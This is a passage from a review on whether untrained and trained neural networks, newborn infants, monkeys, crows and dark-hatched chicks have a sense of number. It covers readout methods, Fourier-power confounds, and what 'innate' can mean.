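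Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, gave people and networks the same task, choosing which of two images had more dots. Number ranged from 7 to 28, and size and spacing also varied over a fourfold range. The researchers modeled the probability of choosing the image on the right as

P = ½ + (1 − γ)(Φ(z) − ½),

z = β₀ + β₁ log₂(number ratio) + β₂ log₂(size ratio) + β₃ log₂(spacing ratio).

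Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns z into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant γ, set to 0.01, allows for occasional random answers, and β₀ accounts for a tendency to favor one side. The coefficients β₁, β₂ and β₃ measure the influence of number, size and spacing. An observer who used only number would have β₂ and β₃ equal to zero, while one who used only total contour would have a β₁ three times as large as β₂.

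The three coefficients also define a direction in a three-dimensional space, and each cue has its own direction. The closer an observer's direction is to a cue's, the better that cue describes the observer's choices. The direction for number is 45° from the one for total area but only 18.4° from the one for total contour, so total contour is the hardest of the common cues to distinguish from number.

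| Observers | Angle from number | Angle from total contour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 adults | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after 1 pass through the training images | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

Number described the adults' choices best, although size or spacing detectably influenced 35 of the 40 adults. The networks' choices were closer to contour than to number early in training and closer to number at the end. Testolin and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the networks' responses at both stages, so they attribute the change to the responses rather than to the classifier.

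Unlike AlexNet, these networks were deep belief networks, with no convolutional filters and two fully connected layers that learned to reproduce their input images without labels. They also learned from dot images instead of photographs. The 144 networks covered 12 architectures with 12 sets of initial weights each, and the results varied little.

This experiment shows that classifiers can choose the larger number while relying heavily on contour. It does not describe untrained networks, because even the earliest test came after a full pass through 65,912 dot images. If the trend extends back to random weights, untrained networks would rely on contour at least as much, but the experiment cannot establish that, especially for a convolutional network.

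Testolin and colleagues also examined the networks' responses without a classifier. For the best-performing architecture, they measured how much the responses differed between each pair of image types, and compared this with how much the images differed in each visual quantity. After one pass, the rank correlation was highest for convex hull, at 0.69, followed by contour at 0.52 and number at 0.51. After 200 passes, all three had fallen, to 0.33 for number and contour and 0.30 for the hull. The fully trained networks' choices therefore followed number more closely than their overall responses did, probably because the classifier could pick out the most useful part of those responses.

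The result of such an experiment also depends on how much each quantity varies in the images. If dot size varied much more than number, a response that depended equally on both would mostly reflect size. Testolin and colleagues gave number, size and spacing equal ranges so that none would be more prominent than the others. Natural scenes may not have this balance, and Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2024) caution that synthetic training images may not reflect the statistics of natural environments.

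### Fourier power as a rival explanation

The regression would attribute to number any signal that rises with number and barely changes with size or spacing, even if it came from another image property. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* (Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues, 2022) identifies a property that behaves almost exactly this way. Units that follow this property may be responding to contrast at certain spatial scales rather than to the number of separate objects.

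Paul and colleagues calculated a property they call aggregate Fourier power from the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations. The narrower the stripes, the higher their spatial frequency. The size of each component shows how much contrast the image has at that frequency and orientation. To get aggregate Fourier power, they added up the absolute sizes of the components across all orientations, from the lowest frequencies to the first clear dip in the spectrum.

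For dots of a fixed size, the sum grew roughly as

power ∝ n^0.47.

Going from 4 to 16 dots raises it by a factor of about 1.9. An exponent close to one half makes sense for randomly placed dots. At each frequency, every dot contributes a wave whose position depends on the dot's position. The waves partly cancel, so the amplitude of their sum typically grows as the square root of the number of dots.

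Enlarging a dot confines its contrast to a narrower range of low frequencies but makes the components in that range larger, so dot size has little effect on the sum of the components. For a single circle, the sum was nearly constant at diameters above 3 pixels. It rose slightly as dots moved apart. Most regular polygons gave about the same sum as circles, although triangles gave higher values and most stars gave lower ones.

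Part of this constancy comes from how the researchers calculated the sum. They stopped adding at the dip, which lies at a lower frequency for larger dots. A fixed cutoff would include more of a large dot's spectrum than a small dot's, making the sum depend on dot size. Paul and colleagues think the visual system is unlikely to adjust the cutoff this way, and say it is unclear why responses in early visual cortex are nevertheless independent of item size. The same problem applies to convolutional networks, whose filters have fixed dimensions.

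### Evidence from brains and networks

Paul and colleagues tested the idea in people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Participants saw displays of one to seven dots, alternating with periods of twenty dots. Five of the eleven participants saw four kinds of display: constant dot size, constant total area, constant total contour, and all the dots packed into a small area.

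In the first areas of visual cortex, activity in the part of each area that corresponds to the dots' location rose with number. Fourier power predicted these responses better than the logarithm of number did. In later areas, where responses peaked at particular numbers, number was the better predictor. Both differences were statistically reliable but small, with median differences in explained variance of 0.5 percentage points in early visual cortex and 1 point in the later areas. The two predictors rise together, so these displays could separate them only slightly.

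The recordings also matter for the summation model, in which peaked responses come from summing inputs that rise with number and inputs that fall with it. Paul and colleagues found no falling responses in early visual cortex. They found some next to the areas with peaked responses, and suggest that these cells may prefer numbers below one. These findings do not refute the model, since a peak does not require falling inputs.

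Paul and colleagues reanalyzed sixteen published response curves from neural networks. Eight came from the monotonic units in Kim and colleagues' untrained AlexNet, and eight came from a network that Stoianov and Zorzi had trained to reproduce images. The curves followed Fourier power more closely than they followed the logarithm of number.

This evidence concerns only the shape of the curves. Fourier power and the logarithm of number both rise quickly and then more slowly, and the comparison shows which curve fits better. A quadratic curve with no connection to Fourier analysis fitted about as well as Fourier power. The researchers did not show the networks new images in which Fourier power and number changed separately. They also left out the units with peaked responses, so they did not test whether number-selective units follow Fourier power.

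### Whether such a signal is an alternative to number

A unit whose inputs follow Fourier power could still represent number. Any visual system has to calculate number from light and contrast, and Paul and colleagues argue that the brain could do this simply by using Fourier power. In their account, the brain does not need to identify each object before adding its contribution.

Fourier power needs two corrections before it can serve as an estimate of number. It grows more slowly than number, so a later stage would have to raise it to a power of about 2.1. It also grows in proportion to the contrast between the dots and the background, whereas people see the same number in a faint display as in a strong one, as long as the dots remain visible. Uncorrected, sixteen dots at half contrast would produce the same signal as fewer than four at full contrast. Divisive normalization could correct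 for this by dividing the signal by the average contrast of the dots.

These differences suggest tests for an untrained network. Reducing the contrast of all the dots lowers Fourier power without changing number, so a unit that represents number should keep its preferred numerosity. Phase scrambling instead preserves Fourier power but destroys the dots, because it keeps the strength of every striped component and shifts the components' positions at random. A unit that still responded most to scrambled eight-dot images would be responding to the spectrum, since those images no longer contain eight objects.

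Fourier power also does not fully explain how many items people see. People see fewer items when thin bars join pairs of dots. Paul and colleagues found that rotating the bars and dots to break the connection left Fourier power the same, but people see more items when the connection is broken. The illusion must therefore involve a later process that groups connected parts into one object. It is harder to determine whether an untrained network has a comparable process than whether it has units with a preferred number of dots.

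### Objects in realistic scenes

In dot images, simple image statistics can easily stand in for number because nearly all the contrast comes from the dots. In a realistic scene, the background also contributes contrast. If each object adds 100 pixels of edge and different backgrounds add between 2,000 and 5,000, going from 4 to 8 objects adds 400 pixels, less than a seventh of the 3,000-pixel difference between the extreme backgrounds. The output of a classifier that relied on the total amount of edge would therefore depend mostly on the background.

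Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, tested networks on photorealistic computer-generated scenes with varied objects and surroundings. In convolutional networks trained to recognize objects, patterns of activity distributed over many units carried information about number despite this variation. Untrained networks failed to discriminate the numbers, and their responses appeared to reflect low-level summary statistics instead of the number of separate objects.

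The trained networks' success shows that a convolutional network could extract information about number from the scenes, so the untrained networks' failure does not mean the task was impossible for this type of model. Training gave the networks something that random filters did not provide, even though it did not teach them to judge number. Chapalain and colleagues caution against using untrained networks as models of early numerical abilities. Their study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, which is a reason to treat this recommendation with some care.

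Another comparison of a pretrained and an untrained AlexNet supports the same conclusion. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* reports that number coding in real-world scenes depended on visual experience. It suggests that this coding may come from learning to separate objects from their background. Dots on a uniform background require very little such separation, because every bright region is already an item.

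The failure on scenes is compatible with good performance on dots. Cho and colleagues trained a linear classifier to choose the dot array with the larger number and tested it under eight combinations of dot color and background. Using responses from an untrained AlexNet, the classifier was right between 79.5% and 84.7% of the time. The random network's responses therefore supported comparisons beyond white dots on black, but every condition used dots, and quantities such as total contour could still have helped the classifier choose.

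The results with scenes are evidence against the stronger claim that units in untrained networks encode number abstractly, regardless of what the items are and where they appear. These networks may still contain information about number. The signal that is clear in dot images could also be present in scenes but be too weak, compared with the effects of the objects and background, for a classifier to use.

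## What can be read out from an untrained network

A layer can carry a clear number signal even if few of its units pass the ANOVA criterion. The number-trained network of Brandes and colleagues, for example, judged number well even though it had only 19 selective units. Researchers therefore also examine all the units of a layer together, usually by training a simple classifier on their responses.

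Suppose a unit responds more to 16 dots than to 8, by 5% of the standard deviation of its responses. An observer who saw only this unit's response would pick the right number 51% of the time. Averaging the responses of 10,000 such units would raise this to 99% if they varied independently. Real units share filters and inputs, so they do not vary independently and the gain is smaller. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) describes number in a deep network this way, as a population code over the hidden units.

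### What a linear readout measures

A linear readout multiplies each unit's response by a weight and adds up the results. To compare images A and B, it calculates

score = Σ aᵤ rᵤ(A) + Σ bᵤ rᵤ(B) + c,

where rᵤ is the response of unit u, and it chooses A if the score is positive. The experimenter supplies pairs of images with the correct answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a and b to fit them. The network's own weights stay fixed.

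As in Kim and colleagues' comparison task, the readout is trained on number labels that the network never received. If it succeeds on new images, number can be decoded from a weighted sum of the network's responses. That would not show that the network itself judges number, or that a later stage could find suitable weights without labels.

Researchers use linear readouts because a more powerful classifier could work out the number by itself, even from the pixels. But a pair of images produces 86,528 responses in AlexNet's conv5, so even a linear readout trained on 800 pairs has more than a hundred weights per pair. It could fit almost any set of answers to those pairs, including random ones, so only its accuracy on new images matters.

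A failed readout is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing, it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot use, or the algorithm may not have found good weights. Cho and colleagues tested an untrained vision transformer, DeiT III, and its readout scored exactly 50.0% in all six difficult comparison conditions. A readout that always chose the same side would get this score, so the problem may have been in fitting the readout.

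### The baselines a readout needs

Chance is a weak baseline, because simple properties of the images can produce scores well above it. A better baseline is the same readout trained on raw pixels, without the network. If black is 0 and white is 1, a readout with equal weights for all pixels measures the total white area. When all dots are the same size, that area is enough to compare the numbers of dots almost perfectly.

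When total area is constant, the pixel readout can no longer use area to distinguish numbers. If the dots can fall anywhere, each pixel is equally likely to be white whether the image contains four large dots or sixteen small ones, so the readout's average score is the same for both numbers, whatever its weights. If a readout of the network's responses still succeeds on such images, the network's filtering and rectification have made number easier to read out than it was from the pixels.

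Another useful baseline is to add up all the responses in the layer and choose the image with the larger sum. An untrained AlexNet's total activity probably grows with the combined length of the edges in the image, as explained earlier, so this rule might do well. If a readout with thousands of weights did no better, the differences between units would add nothing to its accuracy.

A readout from number-selective units also needs to be compared with a readout from an equal number of units chosen at random from the same layer, because the random units might perform just as well.

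### A fully connected network before and after experience

In *Numerosity discrimination in deep neural networks*, Testolin, Zou and McClelland (2020) measured how well number could be read out from a network before training and how this changed with training. They used a stack of two autoencoders (networks that learn to compress an image and then reconstruct it) rather than a convolutional network. The stack had 900 inputs, one for each pixel of a 30 × 30 image, followed by fully connected layers of 80 and 400 units.

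The test images showed 1 to 32 white rectangles on black, with total area varying independently of number. The researchers trained a classifier on the last layer's responses to decide whether an image had more items than a reference number, either 8 or 16. They summarized its performance by the Weber fraction w in

P("more") = Φ( ln(n / reference) / w ),

where n is the number of items and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A smaller w means finer discrimination.

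With random weights, w was about 1.6 at the best settings. The table shows how reliably 16 items would be recognized as more than 8 at this and other values of w, if the formula holds exactly.

| Observer | Weber fraction | Correct on 16 against 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | about 1.6 | 67% |
| Human newborns (estimate) | 1.5 | 68% |
| Network with a trained first layer and a random second layer | 0.37 | 97% |
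| Fully trained networks | 0.2 to 0.4 | 96% to over 99.9% |

When the reference is 8 items, an untrained network would be right three times out of four only if the other set had about 24. This is well above guessing but still poor discrimination. It fits the earlier argument that fully connected layers of random weights have no built-in link to number.

The result also depended on the width of the weight distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.1, w was 1.58, but with 0.01 it was 4.55, which corresponds to 56% correct on 16 against 8. This is probably because the units become almost linear when their inputs are very small. The network's output is then nearly a weighted sum of pixels, which cannot track number when area varies independently. Testolin, Zou and McClelland point out that the widths at which their networks performed best, between 0.1 and 0.5, match those recommended in general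 theory about initializing networks.

The similarity to newborns is only approximate. The estimate of 1.5 for newborns comes from an experiment that timed how long babies looked at displays, whereas the network's figure comes from a classifier trained with correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that newborns could not have had such training. The network's figure was also calculated as if only one of the two numbers were noisy, because the classifier compares each image with a fixed reference. Studies of people usually assume that both are noisy, which would give a w of about 1.1 for the same performance.

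The networks then learned to reconstruct 2.8 million images without any number labels. Their number discrimination improved quickly at first and more slowly later, as it does in children. This happened both with artificial images and with images made from photographs by replacing each object with a white rectangle. After training, the networks discriminated numbers most finely when all numbers were equally common and area varied independently of number.

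Training only the first layer produced most of this improvement. When Testolin, Zou and McClelland left the second layer random, w was between 0.37 and 0.38 for every width of the random weights tested. Random weights can therefore preserve number information well if the layer below supplies suitable features. The researchers suggest that a completely random network may provide only a rough signal that follows area, item size or density. Earlier research found that networks with basic visual filters discriminated number accurately only when it varied together with such quantities, and the researchers saw a similar effect in preliminary tests of their own networks.

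### Comparing numbers from an untrained AlexNet

Cho and colleagues studied how training on photographs changes an untrained AlexNet. The share of number-selective units fell from 7.7% to 5.7% after training, but their tuning became sharper.

The researchers next trained a linear readout to choose which of two arrays had more dots. It was right 84.5% of the time for the untrained network and 85.4% for the pretrained one. Both readouts used 256 selected units rather than the whole layer, and the comparison did not include 256 unselected units.

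It also did not include a readout from raw pixels, which would have been a useful comparison. The images came from three stimulus sets, each of which held either dot size, total area or the array's outline constant. Suppose that the pairs came equally from the three sets and that total area reliably grew with number in two of them. A pixel readout that measured only total area would be right on every pair from those two sets and on half the pairs from the constant-area set, or about 83% overall. The actual pairs may have differed, but a score of 84.5% is not clearly better than measuring area.

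The untrained network's readout also did well on arrays that mixed black and white dots, and area is a less likely explanation for that result. If the background is a middle gray, black and white dots cancel in a weighted sum of pixels, so the readout must have used something else. It could still have used total edge length, because both kinds of dot have edges.

With the whole layer and two-colored arrays, the readouts were right 93.2% of the time for the untrained AlexNet and 95.8% for the pretrained one. Naming the exact number of dots, from 1 to 30, was harder: the readout was right on 21.4% of images for the untrained network and 29.2% for the pretrained one, with average errors of 1.85 and 1.27 dots. Always giving the middle answer would give an average error of 7.48 dots, so the untrained network's responses contain a good deal of information about number.

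In a more demanding test, the researchers trained number readouts on arrays with mostly black dots and tested them on arrays with mostly white dots, and vice versa. Accuracy averaged 85.8% for the untrained network and 92.0% for the pretrained one. Pretraining on photographs improved number readout more clearly here than in the standard comparison.

### When count and proportion conflict

The largest difference between the untrained and pretrained AlexNet that Cho and colleagues emphasize is on the task described earlier, choosing the array with the higher proportion of white dots. When the correct array had fewer white dots than the other (for instance, 6 white and 2 black against 10 white and 10 black), the untrained network was 49.9% accurate and the pretrained one 60.6%. The task comes from research on children aged three to nine, in which younger children were near chance on such trials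 and older children did better.

The untrained network's readout was right 76.9% of the time when the array with the higher proportion also had more white dots, and 49.9% of the time when it had fewer. This pattern suggests that the readout used some information about proportion and was also biased toward the array with more white dots. These influences reinforce each other on the first kind of pair and cancel on the second, so the score of 49.9% does not mean that the readout had no information about proportion.

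A simple model separates them. Let p be the gain in accuracy from information about proportion, and c the pull toward more white dots, both in percentage points:

accuracy when they agree = 50 + p + c,

accuracy when they conflict = 50 + p − c.

Training on photographs raised p, the information about proportion, from 13.4 to 19.8 and lowered c, the pull of the count, from 13.5 to 9.2. The model is rough, since pairs in which count and proportion conflict may also be harder for other reasons.

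In 640 of the 800 test pairs, the array with the higher proportion also had more white dots. Always choosing the array with more white dots would therefore be right 80% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the untrained network's readout and 75.2% for the pretrained network's.

Cho and colleagues also ran the opposite test, which, unlike the results above, measures how well the readout judges number. The readout chose the array with more dots, and proportion was the distraction. The arrays differed by only one dot, as in 20 against 21.

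| Choosing the larger number | Proportion agrees | Proportion conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained AlexNet | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| Pretrained AlexNet | 71.3% | 68.1% |

The untrained network scored no lower on pairs where number and proportion conflicted than on pairs where they did not. The pretrained network scored higher than the untrained one on both, so training made number discrimination finer, with no sign that it also made the network less influenced by proportion.

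### The angle and overlap between number and proportion

To explain the effect of training, Cho and colleagues compared how number and proportion change the responses of a whole layer. They treated the layer's responses to an image as a point in a space with one axis per unit, then averaged the points for all images with the same number, which gave 30 average points. For AlexNet, they defined the number direction as the line along which these averages spread out most, and described proportion by a plane calculated from the averages for seven levels of proportion. For the other architectures, they used one plane for number and another for proportion.

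The principal angle measures how different these directions are. In AlexNet it is the angle between the number line and the proportion plane. If u is a step of length 1 in the number direction and V contains two perpendicular directions that span the plane, then

cos θ = ‖Vᵀu‖.

The angle θ between the number line and the proportion plane was 5.8° in the untrained AlexNet and 31.6° in the pretrained one. At 0°, a change in number would look like some change in proportion, and at 90° it would have no effect within the plane. The component of a number step outside the plane is sin θ times the step's length, so it rose from 10% to 52% of that length. Number and proportion were still far from independent after training.

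Overlap measures how easily responses to different images can be confused. The researchers fitted a bell-shaped cloud to the responses for each of 495 combinations of white and black dots, and averaged the overlap between all pairs of clouds. For two clouds of the same shape with centers d standard deviations apart, the overlap is

exp(−d² / 8).

The measure equals 1 when the clouds coincide, 0.61 when they are two standard deviations apart and 0.14 when they are four apart. The table gives its values before and after training on photographs, along with how accurately a readout of the whole layer chooses the larger number.

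| Architecture | Angle | Overlap | Number comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5.8° → 31.6° | 0.282 → 0.083 | 93.2% → 95.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4° → 24.9° | 0.694 → 0.109 | 90.8% → 96.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.3° → 25.8° | 0.524 → 0.137 | 78.8% → 95.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 16.9° → 29.9° | 0.532 → 0.094 | 58.9% → 96.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.4° → 11.7° | 0.534 → 0.181 | 97.4% → 96.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.8° → 20.6° | 0.187 → 0.073 | 96.8% → 98.4% |
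| Swin-T | 22.3° → 38.4° | 0.248 → 0.087 | 86.5% → 96.4% |
| DeiT III-L/16 | 0.5° → 21.0° | 0.261 → 0.135 | 73.8% → 97.6% |
| UniCL Swin-T | 18.1° → 18.8° | 0.245 → 0.146 | 84.2% → 96.9% |
| gMLP-S | 0.7° → 33.3° | 0.207 → 0.154 | 95.4% → 96.4% |
| Vim-S | 9.8° → 26.2° | 0.631 → 0.123 | 64.6% → 95.5% |
| PoolFormer-S24 | 1.7° → 39.8° | 0.352 → 0.111 | 67.1% → 96.2% |

In all twelve architectures, training increased the angle and reduced the overlap, although the angle barely changed in UniCL Swin-T. Ten of the rows each describe a single network before and after training, so small differences between architectures mean little.

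Before training, the accuracy with which number can be read out ranges from 58.9% in EfficientNet to 97.4% in DenseNet. The angle does not explain this variation, since it is 16.9° in EfficientNet and only 2.4° in DenseNet. A readout that only has to choose the larger number can succeed even if number and proportion change the responses in nearly the same direction.

Cho and colleagues also altered the responses of pretrained networks directly. Widening the angle hardly changed how accurately a new readout identified number and proportion. But it made the readout for each quantity less dependent on the other, so removing the variation along one quantity's directions did less damage to the readout of the other. Reducing the overlap improved accuracy as well, but this was almost guaranteed because the method moved each response closer to the average for its own combination of dots, which used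 the correct answers for the test images.

### What different kinds of training change

Separating number from proportion did not require training on labeled photographs. Cho and colleagues trained AlexNet in several other ways, all without number labels. Two were self-supervised, meaning the network learned from the images alone. SimCLR trains a network to respond similarly to two altered copies of the same image, and RotNet trains it to recognize how far an image has been rotated. Another version learned from labeled photographs whose sharpness, color and contrast gradually improved, as an infant's vision does. They also used SimCLR to train on four kinds of artificial image.

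| Training of AlexNet | Angle | Overlap | Number comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.282 | 93.2% |
| Photographs, correct labels | 31.6° | 0.083 | 95.8% |
| Photographs, shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.565 | 68.9% |
| Photographs, infant-like vision | 51.9° | 0.084 | 95.7% |
| Photographs, SimCLR | 46.8° | 0.065 | 96.7% |
| Photographs, RotNet | 32.6° | 0.102 | 93.3% |
| Random noise | 1.6° | 0.561 | 65.8% |
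| Striped gratings | 35.5° | 0.211 | 89.0% |
| Images with varied frequencies and colors | 39.9° | 0.062 | 96.4% |
| Computer-generated geometric patterns | 58.3° | 0.052 | 96.7% |

Training on geometric patterns separated number and proportion most strongly, so natural photographs are not essential. They are also not sufficient. When the researchers assigned the photographs' labels at random, training left the network with a smaller angle, more overlap and a much worse number readout than it had with its initial random weights. After this training, its readout of exact number had an average error of 9.20 dots, worse than always giving the middle answer.

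Separation can increase while number readout gets worse. Gratings raised the angle to 35.5° and reduced the overlap, but accuracy on number comparison fell from 93.2% to 89.0%.

The network trained on noise is an exception to the link between overlap and performance. On pairs where white-dot count and proportion conflicted, its readout judged proportion correctly 72.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the network trained on labeled photographs, even though its responses overlapped far more. On pairs where count and proportion agreed, it scored only 52.3%, compared with 78.9% for the photograph-trained network. Cho and colleagues say the source of this exception is unclear.

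The simple model above offers a partial explanation. For the noise-trained network, p is 12.4 and c is −10.1, so its readout was biased toward the array with fewer white dots. The untrained network's p is 13.4, so the two networks carried about the same information about proportion. The noise-trained network scored 72.5% on conflicting pairs and the untrained network 49.9%, mainly because their readouts were biased in opposite directions. The score on conflicting pairs alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a network represents proportion.

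### Whether the selective units matter

A readout shows that number is available in a layer but not which units supply it. In the workshop paper *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Truong, Noei and Karami (2024) investigated this by removing units. They started from a table of how dissimilar people perceive each pair of numbers to be, and kept only the units that best helped the network reproduce it. They then compared these units with those that passed the ANOVA criterion.

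The study used CORnet, a convolutional network with four stages modeled on areas of the primate visual system. *Modeling Cognition by Pruning and Topography-Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Truong, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, describes three versions of the network. One was untrained, one was trained to recognize objects in ImageNet photographs, and one was trained to recognize objects and then to distinguish ten numbers between 6 and 29.

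The units that mattered for matching human behavior were often not the number-selective ones, and they fitted the behavioral data better than those did. Truong and colleagues concluded that number-selective units are not critical for representing number at the population level. Part of the better fit may come from the method, because units chosen to match the behavioral data have an advantage over units chosen by another test, especially on the images used to choose them. The limited overlap between the two groups is stronger evidence for the conclusion, because it shows that the ANOVA criterion missed many of the units most useful for reproducing how people perceive number.

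## What the finding implies for the claim that number sense is innate

Kim and colleagues offered their untrained AlexNet as a model of how an animal could perceive number before it has learned anything. Such a model is needed only if inexperienced animals do perceive number. Researchers have tested several species without first training them on number, but the subjects' prior visual experience varied widely.

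| Subjects | Visual experience before the test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn infants | 7 to 100 hours | Looking times |
| Monkeys | A lifetime of ordinary vision | Recordings from single neurons |
| Crows | Ordinary vision | Recordings from single neurons |
| Young chicks | 8 to 12 days | Recordings from single neurons |
| Chicks hatched in the dark | None | Choices and gene activity |

### Newborn infants

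*Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers* (Izard, Sann and colleagues, 2009) tested 48 babies with an average age of 49 hours. Each baby heard two minutes of syllables in groups of a fixed number, such as four or twelve. While the sounds kept playing, the baby then saw four images of colored shapes. Two images had as many shapes as each group had syllables, and two had a different number.

When the numbers were 4 and 12, 15 of 16 babies looked longer at the matching images, and the result was the same for 6 and 18. For 4 and 8, only 11 of 16 did, and the difference in looking time was not significant (p = 0.071). If babies had no preference, 15 or more out of 16 would look longer at the matching images about once in 3,900 experiments, and 11 or more about once in ten. Newborns therefore seem to need a ratio of about 3:1, compared with 2:1 at six months. The researchers excluded another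 50 babies, mostly because they fussed or fell asleep, so the results describe only about half of the babies tested.

The babies could not have matched the sounds to the images by total duration or by density, because the groups of syllables lasted equally long whatever their number, and the shapes had the same size and density. But as a result, twelve syllables followed one another faster than four, and twelve shapes covered more area than four. A baby who associated faster sounds with a larger filled area would look longer at the matching image without perceiving number.

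*The association of brightness with number/duration in human newborns* (Bonn, Netskou and colleagues, 2019) states that newborns spontaneously link changes in number, length and duration. In the paper's own test of 48 newborns, the babies looked longer on average when a change in brightness accompanied a change in the number and duration of sounds. These findings fit a general sense of "more" and "less" at least as well as a sense of number alone.

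Later experiments found similar responses to number in other newborns. In *Typical Crossmodal Numerosity Perception in Preterm Newborns*, Anobile, Morrone and colleagues (2021) found that babies born at 28 to 34 weeks of gestation responded to number much as full-term babies did, although premature birth puts the parietal cortex at risk. The preprint *Neural evidence for an abstract sense of number in humans at birth* reports electrical recordings from the brains of 21 babies no more than three days old. Their brains responded less to images when the number of items matched the number of sounds they had heard earlier, as expected if the response to a repeated number weakens.

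Another preprint, *Newborn infants show neural sensitivity to changes in auditorily presented numerical information*, used sounds instead of images. Newborns heard a repeated two-part sound, and their brains responded differently when it occasionally had one part or three. The preprint describes earlier evidence for innateness in newborns as limited.

### Animals with ordinary vision but no number training

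The monkeys described earlier, which had learned to discriminate colors but not numbers, had number-selective neurons in the prefrontal cortex and in a parietal area called VIP. *Neuronal mechanisms enhancing selectivity of the innate number sense via learning* (Nieder, 2025) describes what changed after researchers taught the same monkeys to judge number. The proportion of selective neurons in the prefrontal cortex rose slightly, and their tuning became sharper. Tuning in VIP did not improve.

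Nieder concludes that VIP encodes number automatically, which he considers consistent with an innate number sense. The result suggests that VIP neurons don't need training to encode number. But ordinary vision could already have tuned the neurons as sharply as possible before the training began.

The evidence from crows has the same limitation. According to The Scientist's *Number selective neurons found in untrained crows' brains*, a 2018 study by Wagener and colleagues found neurons that responded spontaneously to number in crows never trained to distinguish quantities, which suggests that number perception may be hardwired. The experiment rules out training on number as the cause of the neurons' tuning, but it doesn't rule out ordinary vision.

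Monkeys also have neurons whose activity only rises or only falls as number increases, like the inputs in the summation model. In 2007, Roitman and colleagues reported finding them in the lateral intraparietal area, near VIP. *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks* notes that number detectors in a network trained on images of objects resemble these neurons. The recordings show that brains contain both the monotonic and the peaked responses that the summation model requires, but not that the monotonic neurons provide input to the peaked ones.

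Young chicks come closer to having no experience. Kobylkov and colleagues (2022) recorded number neurons in chicks that were 8 to 12 days old. *Numerosity as a visual property* calls these birds neonates and takes the result as a sign that number perception may be inborn in vertebrates. Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024), in *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, point out that the chicks had had plenty of opportunity to see objects. They raise the same problem about zebrafish larvae that discriminated between numbers of vertical bars, because the larvae had spent four days in surroundings with vertical bars.

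### Chicks hatched in the dark

*Origins of Knowledge* points out that it is hard to establish whether humans learn number sense, because nobody can keep a baby from seeing. Chicks can walk soon after hatching, so researchers can hatch them in the dark and test them the first time they see anything. Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues did this with 45 female and 41 male chicks.

Each chick could approach either of two screens with flashing dots. One screen always showed the same number of dots, either 4 or 12, and the other alternated between 4 and 12. The size, spacing and total outline of the dots changed at random on both screens. Because male chicks are usually more attracted to novelty than females, the researchers predicted that males would prefer the alternating number and females the constant one.

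The results agreed with this prediction, but the effects were modest. The 95% confidence interval for the share of time spent near the constant number was 52% to 79% for females and 21% to 50% for males. The males' interval reaches the 50% expected if they had no preference. The chicks' first choices showed the same difference between the sexes (p = 0.02).

Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues argue that the chicks must have noticed number, since everything else changed on both screens. This requires the other quantities to have changed about as much on the constant screen as on the alternating one. If total area stays the same, switching from 4 equal dots to 12 increases the total outline by a factor of 1.7. The random changes in dot size on the constant screen would have had to change the outline by about as much, and they may have done so.

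The researchers also measured the activity of *c-fos*, a gene that switches on in active neurons, in six brain regions of other dark-hatched females. *C-fos* activity differed between the two kinds of display in the right visual Wulst, which contains the counterpart of the mammalian primary visual cortex. It also differed in the region where the older chicks had number neurons (p = 0.05), although one passage of the paper reports it as higher and another as lower.

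The paper's summary refers to several populations of number-selective neurons, but the gene activity of a whole region cannot show whether any single neuron prefers a particular number. The experiment is good evidence that chicks with no visual experience can respond to a threefold change in number. The single-neuron recordings described here all come from animals that had already seen objects.

### Four meanings of "innate"

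People who call number sense innate may mean that it is present at birth, that it is not learned, that genes for number specify it, or that it is dedicated to number. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and an untrained network bears on each of them differently.

| Meaning | Evidence that would support it | What an untrained network can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Present at birth | Success in newborns | Nothing direct |
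| Not learned | Success without relevant experience | An example of number tuning without learning |
| Specified by genes for number | Genes that spread because they improved number perception | A reason to think such genes may be unnecessary |
| Dedicated to number | A mechanism that serves number and little else | A count of units selective for number and for other properties |

An ability present at birth may still depend on earlier experience. *Is 'number sense' a sense?* (Matsushima, 2025) discusses an experiment by Rugani and colleagues with 100 male chicks. They incubated half the eggs in the dark and exposed the other half to light during the last days before hatching, when only the embryo's right eye faces outward. They then trained the chicks to peck at the fourth container in a row of ten and rotated the row. The chicks from the illuminated eggs had developed a left-to-right ordering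 of number.

The light changed how the chicks related number to space, although it gave them no information about number. The ordering was therefore neither learned from examples nor fully fixed by genes. A network with random weights leaves out the stage of development before birth in which activity and stimulation shape the brain's wiring.

The network evidence best fits "innate" in the sense of "not learned." If a unit in a randomly initialized network is tuned to number, learning did not produce the tuning. Shuffled networks and success on comparison tasks give weaker support, because both involve some training.

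### The case for an evolved number system

In *Is there an innate sense of number in the brain?*, Lorenzi, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2025) argue that number sense is innate and that animals need no specific experience to trigger it. They note that estimating number helps animals assess companions, prey and predators, that both vertebrates and invertebrates can do it, and that specific brain regions are involved. They infer that similar evolutionary pressures acted across species and that the ability probably has a common origin, at least among vertebrates.

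They support this with number-selective neurons in newborn animals such as chicks and zebrafish. The chicks in the 2022 recordings were old enough that they could have learned from experience, so the chicks hatched in the dark are better evidence. Those chicks support the claim that number sense is not learned, but not the claims that it is dedicated to number or that evolution selected for it.

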